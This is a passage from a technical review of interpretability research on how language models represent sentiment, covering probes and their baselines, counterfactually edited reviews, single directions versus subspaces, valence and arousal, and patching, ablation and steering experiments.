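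An untrained network should do about as well on sentiment as a lexical baseline. If it matches the trained model, the probe provides no evidence that training the layers made sentiment more accessible. If it does worse, training made a difference, but what the layers learned could still be specific to the style or subject of the reviews.

### Other domains and edited reviews

Film reviews contain many words that predict the rating without expressing an opinion. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, found that linear classifiers trained on IMDB associated "romantic" and "my" with positive reviews, and "horror" and "script" with negative ones.

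To find out how much this matters, Kaushik and colleagues paid people to reverse the sentiment of about 2,500 reviews while changing as little as possible. One editor changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. Most of the incidental words stay, so a classifier that relies on them will tend to keep its original prediction. Kaushik and colleagues also tested their classifiers on other kinds of text. The next table gives the accuracy of three of these classifiers after training on 3,400 unedited IMDB reviews.

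| Classifier | IMDB | Edited IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM on TF-IDF | 85.1% | 54.3% | 81.8% | 74.7% | 61.2% |
| Small network on ELMo embeddings | 82.4% | 61.1% | 82.0% | 79.1% | 69.5% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 90.2% | 86.1% | 85.3% | 80.0% | 79.3% |

With half as much training data, the SVM fell from 80% on the original reviews to 51% on the edited ones, while BERT fell from 87.4% to 82.2%. BERT's advantage may not extend to probes, because fine-tuning changed the model. The network trained on ELMo embeddings is closer to a probe, and its score fell 21 points on the edited reviews.

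The SVM's results also show why testing transfer to another domain isn't enough. Such a test is good at detecting reliance on quirks of film reviews but poor at detecting reliance on vocabulary. The SVM lost only 3 points on Yelp, since words like "great" and "terrible" mean much the same in reviews of films and restaurants, but it did little better than guessing on the edited reviews.

Testing transfer still matters when the training and test texts are unusually similar. Jackson and colleagues trained a probe to tell whether a model had written a text as a British or a Chinese academic, and it classified all 54 held-out texts correctly. But the 270 texts came from only 45 templates, so the training and test sets almost certainly shared templates. The researchers therefore also trained probes on one family of templates and tested them on another. A sentiment study with generated texts would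 need the same precaution.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts write the edits and introduced a stricter score called consistency, the share of sets of related texts in which a classifier gets every text right. A classifier that gets 80% of the originals and 80% of the edited versions right could be consistent on anywhere from 60% to 80% of the pairs. Gardner and colleagues caution that contrast sets can reveal a failure but can't prove that a classifier has learned the right distinction, because no set covers every possible edit.

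Many edits also replace one opinion word with another. In Gardner and colleagues' IMDB example, "copious" gags become "hilarious" ones, a change that a classifier with a good word list could detect. Pairs like "funny, not dull" and "dull, not funny" are harder, because a classifier that only adds up word scores cannot get both right.

### What a convincing claim would require

Suppose a researcher claims that a layer makes the sentiment of whole sentences linearly accessible. The researcher should choose the layer and pooling rule without using the test data, train the probe only on unedited reviews, and then report these comparisons:

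| Comparison | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|
| TF-IDF and lookup-table vectors, with the same training texts | The probe is clearly more accurate, even among reviews with similar TF-IDF scores |
| The same model with random weights | Accuracy is much lower and the description length much greater |
| Reviews of products and restaurants, without retraining | Accuracy falls only slightly |
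| Minimally edited reviews | The probe gets both versions right in most pairs |
| Pairs with the same words in a different order | The probe gets both versions right in most pairs |

Keeping edited reviews out of the training set matters because editing leaves traces. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so a probe trained on both might learn to treat them differently.

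Most of the test data already exists. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) tests sentiment classifiers on IMDB, both sets of edited reviews, SST-2, Amazon and Yelp, and the same texts would work for probes. The same-word pairs would probably have to be written, but they deserve priority because they are the only test in the table that a probe can't pass by adding up word scores.

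## Sentiment as a direction or a subspace

A two-class logistic regression probe has only one weight vector, so it yields a single sentiment direction even if the model represents sentiment along fifty directions. To investigate whether sentiment occupies one direction or a larger subspace, researchers have therefore compared directions found by different methods, tested them on new kinds of text and measured how much sentiment information each direction misses.

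### The sentiment neuron

The simplest possibility is that one number in the vector represents sentiment. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, reported such a number in a recurrent network, which keeps updating one vector as it reads. They trained the network to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon reviews. The network's vector had 4,096 numbers, also called units or neurons.

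They then trained logistic regression on these vectors, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and found that the classifier relied on few units. A suitable threshold on just one unit classified 92.30% of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes this unit as containing "almost all of the sentiment signal".

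Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked that description by retraining the classifier without the neuron.

| Units available to the classifier | SST-2 | Movie Review | Amazon product reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

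The sentiment neuron does almost as well as the full vector on IMDB but is about 3 points worse on the three datasets of shorter texts. Removing it from the vector lowers the score by less than a point on every dataset. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons, and most of these sets beat the sentiment neuron on SST-2. One neuron is therefore nearly enough to classify a review, but the other neurons contain the same information and more. The original comparison couldn't have revealed this because it didn't include the vector without the neuron.

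The final vector also depends heavily on the last few words. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every SST-2 test sentence, the full classifier's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 52.2%. Radford and colleagues describe the neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment, which is not quite the same as the sentiment of the whole review.

### Why a direction need not match a neuron

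A single neuron is a direction whose vector has a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else. Features in the recurrent network may align with such directions because parts of its update rescale each unit separately. Single coordinates have no such special role in a transformer's residual stream.

Tigges and colleagues found that the sentiment directions in their models were not concentrated in a few vector components. If a direction is spread evenly over the 768 components of a GPT-2 small vector, each component accounts for only 0.13% of the direction's squared length. A researcher who examined the components one at a time could easily miss the direction.

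### Four ways to find a direction

Let a be the vector for a text, P the set of positive texts and N the set of negative ones. The last column of the table shows what each method finds for four invented vectors, (1, 5) and (1, −3) for the positive texts and (−1, 3) and (−1, −5) for the negative ones.

| Method | Direction | Uses labels | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | mean of a over P − mean of a over N | Yes | (0.71, 0.71) |
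| 2-means clustering | c₁ − c₀, where c₁ and c₀ are the centres that minimize the total squared distance from each vector to its nearest centre | No | (0, 1) |
| Logistic regression | w / ‖w‖, where w is the probe's weight vector | Yes | close to (1, 0) |
| First principal component | the unit vector u that maximizes Σ (u · (a − ā))², where ā is the mean of all the vectors | No | (0.06, 1.00) |

The first number separates the classes perfectly, while the second varies much more for some unrelated reason, such as topic. The two methods that don't use labels find the topic direction, since topic accounts for most of the variation. The difference of means tilts toward topic because the positive texts happen to score slightly higher on it. Along that direction, the positive text (1, −3) gets −1.4 and the negative text (−1, 3) gets 1.4, so both are misclassified. Logistic regression comes close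 to the right direction because it can give the second number almost no weight.

Tigges and colleagues reduced this risk by using the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it." They took the vector at the adjective, so the texts differed in little besides the adjective. The next table gives the cosines between the resulting directions in the first layer of GPT-2 small. A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles.

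| | 2-means | Logistic regression | First principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 2-means | | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Logistic regression | | | 0.90 |

A random direction had a cosine of at most 0.02 with any of these four. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the methods give noisy estimates of the same direction. A fifth direction, which they trained on the model's output, was also fairly close to the others. But a cosine of 0.79 is an angle of about 38 degrees, so the estimates are not interchangeable. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the direction is an artefact of one method, but because all the methods used vectors from one template at one layer, it doesn't show that other texts would give the same direction.

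### Web text and negation

Tigges and colleagues tested the directions on ordinary writing by projecting tokens from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, onto each one. They had GPT-4 label the sentiment of sampled tokens in context. Along the 2-means direction, most tokens at one end were negative, most at the other end were positive, and most in the wide middle were neutral. Among the top and bottom 0.1% of tokens, the end a token fell at matched its label 78% of the time for 2-means, 80% for the difference of means, 81% for the first principal component, and 89% for logistic regression.

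This is good evidence that a direction from a film-review template generalizes, but mainly for the most extreme tokens. The evidence also comes from the first layer, where the vectors still mostly reflect individual words. Logistic regression did 9 points better than the difference of means, although the two directions are only 8 degrees apart. Either small angles matter a lot for extreme tokens, or the samples were small enough for chance to produce the gap.

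Tigges and colleagues also tested whether context changes a word's projection onto the sentiment direction. They wrote 27 examples of negation, such as "You never fail" and "Don't doubt it", and measured the negated word's projection at layers 1 and 10 of GPT-2 small. The projection changed sign in all 27 examples when the direction was found with logistic regression, in 26 with 2-means, in 24 with the difference of means and in 21 with the first principal component. The projections of "fail" and "doubt" started out negative and became positive after a few layers.

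Neither adding up fixed word scores nor a simple rule that "not" makes everything more negative could produce this result. That rule could explain how Chen and colleagues' probe on BERT handled "not a good movie". However, the projections of "fail" and "doubt" might drift upwards between layers 1 and 10 even without a negation. Running the same words in sentences such as "You often fail" would show whether they do.

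### Good and bad versions of the same event

Positive and negative texts usually differ in subject as well as sentiment, so it is hard to tell what a difference between their vectors represents. Du and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 221 everyday events, each with a good and a bad outcome. In one, a restaurant changes the time of a reservation and either informs the customers clearly or confuses them and makes them wait. GPT-4o wrote each outcome eight times, once in each of four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and once for each of four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers), which produced 3,536 texts.

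For event s in tone or audience u, the difference between the two versions is

Δ(s, u) = h(positive version) − h(negative version)

Du and colleagues added up these differences over 155 training events and scaled the sum to length 1 to get a shared sentiment direction, B. They then examined 33 new events. The table gives medians across layers for the last token's vector.

| Model | Cosine between B and the average difference, for tone and audience | Share of each difference's squared length along B | Length left after removing B |
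|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.957, 0.966 | 24% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.953, 0.960 | 19% | 0.90 |
| Gemma, 7B | 0.975, 0.975 | 30% | 0.83 |

Averaging the token vectors gave similar cosines and shares of 17% to 19%.

The cosines suggest that sentiment has one direction, and the shares suggest that it mostly doesn't, but the two columns measure different things. The shares describe individual events, while the cosines describe averages over many events, and averaging removes whatever the events do not have in common.

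Suppose each difference has length 1, with 0.43 of it along B. The share of squared length along B is then 0.43² = 0.18. The rest, at right angles to B, has length √(1 − 0.18) = 0.90. If the rest points in an unrelated direction for each event, averaging 33 events leaves the 0.43 unchanged but shrinks the rest to 0.90 / √33 = 0.16. The cosine between the average and B is

0.43 / √(0.43² + 0.16²) = 0.94

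So a direction that accounts for less than a fifth of each difference can still match the average almost perfectly. Each average in the study covered 132 differences, from 33 events in four tones or for four audiences. If all 132 were unrelated, the cosine would be 0.98. The four versions of an event are similar, so the cosine should fall between 0.94 and 0.98, as the measured ones do.

### What lies outside the shared direction

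The part of a difference that remains after removing B is

R = Δ − (Δ · B)B

Not all of R can be attributed to sentiment. The good and bad versions of the restaurant story also describe different facts, since only one has customers waiting. A vector that encoded these facts would add to R even if the model represented sentiment in a single direction.

Du and colleagues tested whether R also depends on tone and audience. They averaged R for each tone over the training events, then predicted the tone of each new event from the average closest to its R. These predictions had an accuracy 11 to 36 percentage points above the 95th percentile for shuffled labels. For audience, the margin was 5 to 33 points. The difference between good and bad news therefore varies somewhat between formal and casual texts.

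There are only four tone averages, so they can span at most three dimensions, and two dimensions captured 92% to 95% of the variation among them. Subspaces estimated separately from training and test events matched far better than they did with shuffled labels, so the pattern was also stable. Vocabulary may explain much of this. A formal complaint might contain "inadequately communicated" where a casual one contains "confusing", and these words have different vectors.

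In the erasure test, Du and colleagues removed the three tone dimensions from R and measured how much information about tone remained, using an average of three scores. Between 46% and 54% remained, compared with at least 97% after removing three dimensions based on shuffled labels or chosen at random. For audience, 54% to 64% remained. The subspaces therefore contain much but not all of the information about tone and audience. Because Du and colleagues removed the dimensions from vectors they had already collected, the test doesn't show whether Llama uses the information.

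They also steered Llama as it wrote. The prompt asked for one tone, such as formal, while they added a direction for another, such as casual, at layer 20, after removing that direction's component along B. In 608 blind comparisons, GPT-4o judged the steered sentence closer to the target tone 92.8% of the time. The comparison outputs were written with no steering, a random direction or another tone's direction. The steered sentence kept its positive or negative outcome in 150 of 152 cases.

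This shows that tone can change without sentiment changing, but we can learn little about R from it. Du and colleagues got the steering directions by comparing the vectors of texts in different tones and averaging over positive and negative versions. That average contains what the two versions have in common, whereas R comes from the difference between them. The steering would probably work just as well if good and bad news differed in exactly the same way in every tone.

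### Valence and arousal

Emotion research suggests another kind of subspace. Psychologists often place emotions on a plane with two axes, valence and arousal (how calm or excited an emotion is). Anger, for example, has higher arousal than sadness.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, looked for such a plane in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. For each emotion e, they computed a vector from the last token of each comment:

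v(e) = mean of h over comments with emotion e − mean of h over neutral comments

They found the principal components of the 27 vectors and asked the model to rate the valence and arousal of each emotion word. They then used regression to predict the ratings from each vector's coordinates on those components. With z(e) for the coordinates and y(e) for the valence rating, both centred on their averages, they chose β to minimize

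Σ (z(e) · β − y(e))² + λ‖β‖²

The second term penalizes large weights. Combining the components with the weights β gives the valence axis. The same procedure gives an arousal axis, which they adjusted to be perpendicular to the valence axis.

In Llama, the first principal component alone had a correlation of up to 0.89 with valence, while no single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal. The fitted axes reached 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, but these figures are inflated because the regression used the same 27 emotions to find the axes.

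On the resulting plane, the emotions form a rough circle, with joy and gratitude opposite sadness and grief. Sun and colleagues measure how round it is by dividing the average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of the distances. The best values were 4.1 for Llama and 2.8 to 3.1 for the two Qwen models, so the standard deviation was about a quarter to a third of the average distance.

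Comparing the axes with human ratings is a better test, because it uses words that were not used to fit them. Sun and colleagues projected 44,728 English words onto the two axes. The correlation with human ratings was 0.71 for valence, at layer 6, but only 0.23 for arousal, at layer 7, so the valence axis accounts for about half of the variation in valence ratings and the arousal axis for about 5% of the variation in arousal ratings. The researchers point out that arousal depends on the situation, which a single word does not convey.

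Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found a different shape: a V with neutral at the point, positive emotions along one arm and negative emotions along the other. They trained a probe to distinguish each pair of emotions, treated its accuracy as the distance between the two, and drew the emotions on a plane that preserved these distances as well as possible. The layout matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance at 36 of 42 layers in Gemma 2 and 17 of 32 in Mistral.

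The circle and the V may be compatible. Sun and colleagues subtracted the neutral comments and plotted only the emotions, so their figure has no neutral point where the two arms of a V could meet. They also chose their axes to fit the ratings, which Choi and Weber did not.

Choi and Weber add that the distances in Gemma are spread over about 17 dimensions, so a plane leaves out a lot. That figure partly reflects how they measured distance. Their probes distinguished most pairs of emotions with over 90% accuracy, which makes the distances nearly equal, and 20 equally distant emotions need 19 dimensions however the model represents them.

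Other studies from 2026 report consistent results for valence but not for arousal. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, built vectors for 171 emotions in Gemma 2 from stories written by another model. The valence correlation of 0.72 was stable, but the arousal correlation of 0.67 appeared only in late layers and only with all 171 emotions included. In the lookup table, before the model processes any context, the correlations were already 0.48 for valence and 0.18 for arousal. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the first component and valence, and less consistent results for arousal, but it covers only six emotions.

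The direction found for valence can vary even when its correlation with valence is stable. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), the researchers recovered valence in both models they tested, but the axis changed from layer to layer and depended on which stories they used to find it.

### Whether the valence axis is the sentiment direction

A text's valence can differ from its sentiment, so the directions for valence and sentiment could differ too. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, compared emotion and sentiment directions in two small Qwen2.5 models. They built directions for eight emotions, which together span seven dimensions, and computed a sentiment direction as the difference of means between positive and negative texts. Between 41% and 67% of the sentiment direction's squared length lay inside the emotion subspace, compared with about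 1% or less for seven random dimensions. The overlap is large, but the other 33% to 59% lay outside the emotion subspace.

The cosine between the sentiment direction and a valence axis (the four positive emotions minus the four negative ones) was only 0.04 to 0.23 at first. It rose to 0.55 to 0.72 after Khan and colleagues removed one component from the emotion vectors. That component accounted for over 99% of the variation among neutral texts, so it played the same role as topic in the small example above. A low cosine between two directions may therefore come from a large component unrelated to sentiment.

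In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) tested whether a valence axis can classify reviews without sentiment labels. The axis was the first principal component of nine average vectors, one for each of eight emotions and one for neutral, all from short written scenes. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a random positive SST-2 sentence scored higher on this axis than a random negative one 77% of the time, compared with 83% for a probe trained on labels. But that probe was weak. Di Palma and colleagues classified 95% of SST-2 sentences correctly from the last token of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which implies at least 90% on Radwan's measure. The valence axis contains sentiment information, but much less than a good probe can find.

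### When both descriptions are right

The number of dimensions found in these studies depends partly on the labels. The differences between class means span one dimension for two classes, at most three for four tones, and at most seven for eight emotions. Sun and colleagues found a plane because they fitted two ratings. None of these numbers measures how many dimensions the model uses for sentiment.

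Different sets of directions can also describe the same subspace. Besides the sentiment direction y, Tigges and colleagues found a direction x that marks words with any strong evaluation, good or bad. Positive words then lie along x + y and negative words along x − y. We could equally say that the model has a "positive" direction and a "negative" one, since both pairs span the same plane. With neutral words near zero, this arrangement would also look like Choi and Weber's V.

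Sentiment can be both "one direction" and "a subspace" if a single direction contains everything that a linear probe can use to tell positive from negative, and the other dimensions contain details such as tone, intensity or the particular emotion. To test this, researchers can remove the direction and train a new probe on what is left. If the new probe still separates positive from negative texts, one direction was not enough. The sentiment neuron failed a test of this kind, because the classifier did just as well without it. Du and colleagues used what was left to predict tone and audience, but did not test whether it could predict if a new text was positive or negative, so their results leave this question open.

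Tigges and colleagues also raise the possibility that their direction is only the main component of several task-specific directions. Suppose film reviews, restaurant reviews and descriptions of moods each have their own direction, with 0.90 of its length along a common direction and 0.44 at right angles to it. The common direction would work well on all three tasks. But if the parts at right angles were unrelated, probes trained on different tasks would have a cosine of only 0.81 with each other.

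## Interventions on the sentiment direction

Researchers have to intervene on a sentiment direction to test whether it affects what a model writes. Tigges and colleagues did this in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of decoder models.

### Four interventions on one review

Suppose a model receives "This movie was great. Review sentiment:" and has to continue with "Positive" or "Negative". A logit is the model's score for a vocabulary token. The logit difference, here the logit of "Positive" minus the logit of "Negative", should be above zero for this review and below zero for "This movie was terrible."

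To keep the arithmetic simple, let each word's vector have two numbers, one along the sentiment direction and one for everything else. The vector for "great" is (4, 2), and the vector for "terrible" is (−3, 1).

| Intervention | What the researcher does at "great" | New vector |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Replaces the whole vector with the one from "terrible" | (−3, 1) |
| Directional patching | Replaces only the sentiment component | (−3, 2) |
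| Directional ablation | Sets the sentiment component to zero | (0, 2) |
| Steering | Subtracts 10 along the sentiment direction | (−6, 2) |

A real sentiment direction d involves all the numbers in the vector h, so researchers first compute the component h · d. If d has length 1 and h′ is the vector from the other review, directional patching produces

h − (h · d)d + (h′ · d)d

Ablation leaves out the last term, and steering simply adds a multiple of d to h.

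Patching the whole vector can't show that sentiment caused a change in output, because the two words may differ in other ways. Researchers also have to limit the patch to some positions. If they replaced the whole vectors at every position, the later layers would receive exactly what they receive from the other review, so the output would be the same whichever layer they patched.

Directional patching changes only the sentiment component and gives it a value that occurs in a real review. Ablation sets the component to zero to test whether the model can do without it, but zero may not be neutral. If neutral words average 1 along the direction, zero is slightly negative. Researchers therefore sometimes use mean ablation, which substitutes an average value. Steering can push a vector outside its normal range, as in the example, where −6 is twice as negative as "terrible".

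### Training a direction to change the output

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the layers after the one being probed, which play no part in training a probe. It starts from an arbitrary direction, replaces a positive review's component along that direction with a negative review's, runs the rest of the model and measures how far the logit difference falls. It also does the reverse for negative reviews, then adjusts the direction, but not the model's weights, to make both changes larger.

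Tigges and colleagues trained DAS on the film template they had used for the other directions, with "Conclusion: This movie is" added at the end. They scored the model on continuations such as "great" and "terrible".

A small error in the direction can weaken a patch considerably. Suppose the later layers respond to sentiment along a direction r of length 1. Patching along d then changes the component they respond to by

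[(h′ − h) · d] (d · r)

If two activation vectors differ only along r, patching along d has cos²θ of the full effect, where θ is the angle between d and r. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the logistic regression direction had a cosine of 0.87 with the DAS direction. If the DAS direction were r, patching along the logistic regression direction would have 0.87², or 76%, of the full effect.

### Patching real reviews

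Tigges and colleagues tested the directions on real text, using SST phrases and the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They dropped the 17% of phrases that the model misclassified and formed 460 pairs of phrases with equal numbers of tokens. They then patched the sentiment component at a single layer and reported each method's best layer.

In the table, a shift of 0% means the logit difference did not change, and 100% means it moved to its value for the other text. A flip means the opposite answer now has the higher logit.

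| Direction | Shift, template | Flips, template | Shift, SST | Flips, SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Difference of means | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| 2-means clustering | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| First principal component | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

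Intervening on the logistic regression direction flips 16.8% of Pythia's answers, compared with 0.6% for a random direction, so the output depends on something the probe found. Because the probe's training never involved the output, this is good evidence that Pythia uses the information rather than merely encoding it.

DAS flips more than three times as many answers as logistic regression, but this exaggerates its advantage, because its average shift is only about one and a half times as large. An answer flips only when the shift passes roughly the halfway point, and the average shift is close to that point for DAS but well below it for logistic regression.

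One possible explanation for the remaining gap is that the probe gives weight to features that accompany sentiment but don't affect the later layers.

DAS may also have an unfair advantage, because its training rewards any direction that changes the answer. It could have found one that makes positive words more likely but isn't the direction Pythia normally uses for sentiment. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS can overfit and can push vectors outside their normal range. The direction also worked on SST, where both the texts and the answer words were different, so it is unlikely to work only for the template. But a direction that favours positive words in general would also work on SST.

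DAS can also train a subspace of several dimensions. It flipped 49.0% of the SST answers with two dimensions and 39.4% with three. A larger subspace can always include the best single direction, so these lower scores probably mean that the extra dimensions fitted quirks of the template. The result gives some support to the view that sentiment is represented along a single direction, but training on more varied texts might have made the second dimension useful.

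### Which layers transfer best

Tigges and colleagues found that directions from the template had the largest effect on SST when fitted and patched near the middle of the model. They argue that a direction reflecting only the sentiment of individual words should work best in the first or last layer, so they speculate that the model forms more abstract concepts in its middle layers.

Another of their tests supports the same conclusion but is less reliable. They found directions by clustering film adjectives, then used those directions to classify adverbs in sentences such as "The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination." In the 24-layer GPT-2 medium, accuracy was 50% at layer 0 and 94.7% at layer 11, then fell to 65.8% at layer 12. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 38 adverbs, and such a large change between neighbouring layers makes the exact peak doubtful.

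The middle layers may also be a good place to patch for a simpler reason. The early layers have not yet combined the words, and by the late layers much of the sentiment may already have reached the last token and affected the prediction.

### Sentiment stored at nouns, commas and full stops

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, each with its own weights over the token positions. Tigges and colleagues traced which heads in GPT-2 small contribute to the answer on the film template. They used path patching, which replaces only the information passing from one component to another, and worked backwards from the output. They identified a circuit of nine heads, which works in outline like this:

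1. Heads in layers 6 and 7 copy sentiment information from the adjective and the verb to the second "movie", in "This movie is".
2. Heads in layers 8 to 11 take sentiment information from the adjective, the verb and the second "movie", and add it to the last token.
3. The last token's vector then determines whether a favourable or unfavourable word is more likely to come next.

"Movie" expresses no opinion, but its vector comes to summarize the opinion in the sentence before it. In this short prompt, the summary has only a small effect on the model's output. Patching the path through the two main heads that write to "movie" changed the logit difference by 7% for one head and 4% for the other.

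Patching the whole circuit at the adjective and verb flipped 97% of the answers and lowered the logit difference by 75%. Patching only the component along the sentiment direction flipped 58.3% and lowered the logit difference by 54.8%, so the direction accounts for about three quarters of the drop from the full patch.

Summaries matter more in longer prompts. In one set of stories, Carl hates parties, Jack loves them, and both are invited to a gala. The model must complete "Jack feels very" with "excited" or "nervous". The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia was the smallest model that could do this. Some of its attention heads attend mainly to the comma after "loves parties" and write to the positions of the repeated name and "feels". Later heads then pass the information to the end of the prompt.

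To compare the commas with the phrases before them, Tigges and colleagues held the attention weights fixed, so that the model couldn't respond to a patch by attending to other tokens. They then reversed the preferences:

| What they patched | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Phrases and commas | −75% |
| Phrases only | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The commas therefore contribute about as much as the words that express the preference. The contribution of punctuation relative to these phrases grows as more text follows the preference. In a version with full stops, Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences after each preference, such as a description of someone's hat. With no extra text, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. The ratio rose to 0.63 after 10 extra tokens, 0.92 after 18 and 1.15 after 22.

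The ratio doesn't show whether the full stops became more important or the phrases less so. Either way, a probe or intervention that covers only the opinion words will miss more of the sentiment information in a longer text than in a shorter one.

Models differ in how much they rely on punctuation. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tested this on question answering by setting either the punctuation vectors or all the others to zero. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, the vectors at full stops and question marks were enough for the model to answer the questions, and it did very badly without them. In Gemma, punctuation was sufficient at three layers but never both sufficient and necessary. The questions were not about sentiment, but the difference is a reason not to assume that newer models store as much sentiment at commas as older ones do.

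### How much accuracy depends on the direction

Tigges and colleagues looked for the same effect in real reviews. They added "Review Sentiment:" to SST texts and kept only the texts that contained at least one comma and that the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model classified correctly, so accuracy before any intervention was 100%.

| Intervention | Accuracy | Reduction in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
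| None | 100% | 0% |
| Ablate the DAS direction at every token and layer | 62% | 71% |
| Ablate the DAS direction at commas only | 82% | 18% |
| Replace whole comma vectors with their average | 81% | 17% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model had 50 points of accuracy above chance to lose. Ablating the direction everywhere costs 38 of them:

38 / 50 = 76%

Ablating it only at the commas costs 18:

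18 / 50 = 36%

The commas therefore account for 18 of the 38 points, nearly half of the accuracy that depends on the direction. Replacing the whole comma vectors lowers accuracy by 19 points, only one point more, so almost all the information at the commas that Pythia uses for this task seems to lie along one direction.

The logit difference gives a smaller estimate of the commas' share, about a quarter (18 / 71). Accuracy counts how many answers change, while the logit difference measures how strongly the model favours one answer, so a modest change at the commas could change many answers that the model only slightly favoured. The 50% baseline is also an assumption, because if Pythia mostly gave one answer after the ablation, its accuracy would depend on the proportion of positive reviews in the sample.

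Testing only examples the model already answered correctly makes the drop in accuracy look larger, because the intervention can only turn right answers into wrong ones. Removing a few random directions changed accuracy and logit difference by less than 1%, but this is only weak evidence that the drop isn't caused by disturbing the model in general, because removing a random direction hardly disturbs it. Pythia's vectors at this size have 2,560 numbers, so a random direction contains on average 1/2,560 of a vector's squared length.

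After the full ablation, accuracy is still 12 points above chance, and 29% of the logit difference remains. Tigges and colleagues suggest that they missed parts of the circuitry, or that other components compensate for what they removed. The remaining sentiment information could also lie in other directions, if sentiment occupies a larger subspace.

### Steering and the size of the push

Tigges and colleagues also steered GPT-2 small as it continued a positive review beginning "I really enjoyed the movie, in fact I loved it." As they subtracted larger multiples of the sentiment direction at the first layer, the continuations became steadily more negative and remained fairly coherent. They tested only one prompt, and they are cautious because large multiples can produce vectors that the model would never compute on its own.

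*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) supports that caution, though its tasks did not involve sentiment. Its steering vectors were much larger than the natural changes in the models' vectors, and steering at the natural size had almost no effect. In one of two models, a vector for a different task worked at least as well as the right one when scaled to the same length. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction.

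### Causal studies in newer models

The models in the 2023 study are small by current standards, and Pythia and GPT-2 were not trained to follow instructions. Three studies from 2026 tested related directions in newer models.

In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) patched vectors from good or bad news into a neutral version of the same message. For example, someone was accepted into a PhD programme (good), rejected from it (bad), or received an email about it (neutral). In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and two Qwen2.5 models, patching in good news reportedly had its largest effect 53% to 66% of the way through the layers, and patching in bad news 14% to 27% of the way through.

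This would be a problem for a single sentiment direction, but the definition of the peak is unclear. Venkatesh chose the layer with the largest change in a score that rises with positive words. Bad news should lower that score, so if the changes kept their signs, the chosen layer would be the one where bad news had the least effect. The steering results are easier to interpret. Adding the good-news direction raised the score for 92% to 100% of neutral prompts, although the score mostly contrasts words like "congratulations" with words like "okay" and "noted".

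Radwan ablated the valence axis from the nine emotion averages at every layer and token. The last column is calculated the same way as for Pythia.

| Model | SST-2 accuracy before | After | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 88.0% | 82.5% | 15% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% | 46% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 87.6% | 50.5% | 99% |

Removing random directions reduced performance by less than a point on average. The results support a causal role for valence, but the range from 15% to 99% is hard to explain by sentiment alone. Adding the axis steered Llama and Mistral models but not Qwen, even though ablation had its largest effects in Qwen.

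The axis in Qwen3 may include a large component unrelated to sentiment, like the one that Khan and colleagues removed from their emotion vectors in Qwen2.5. Ablating such an axis could damage the model generally, and three random directions would be a poor control for that damage.

Khan and colleagues steered the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 at one layer by 5% of each vector's length. On SST-2, the sentiment direction changed the log-probability of "positive" relative to "negative" by 2.33, which makes "positive" about ten times as likely relative to "negative". The strongest of 50 random directions changed it by 0.47. The valence axis changed it by 0.34, and by 1.21 after they removed the large neutral component.

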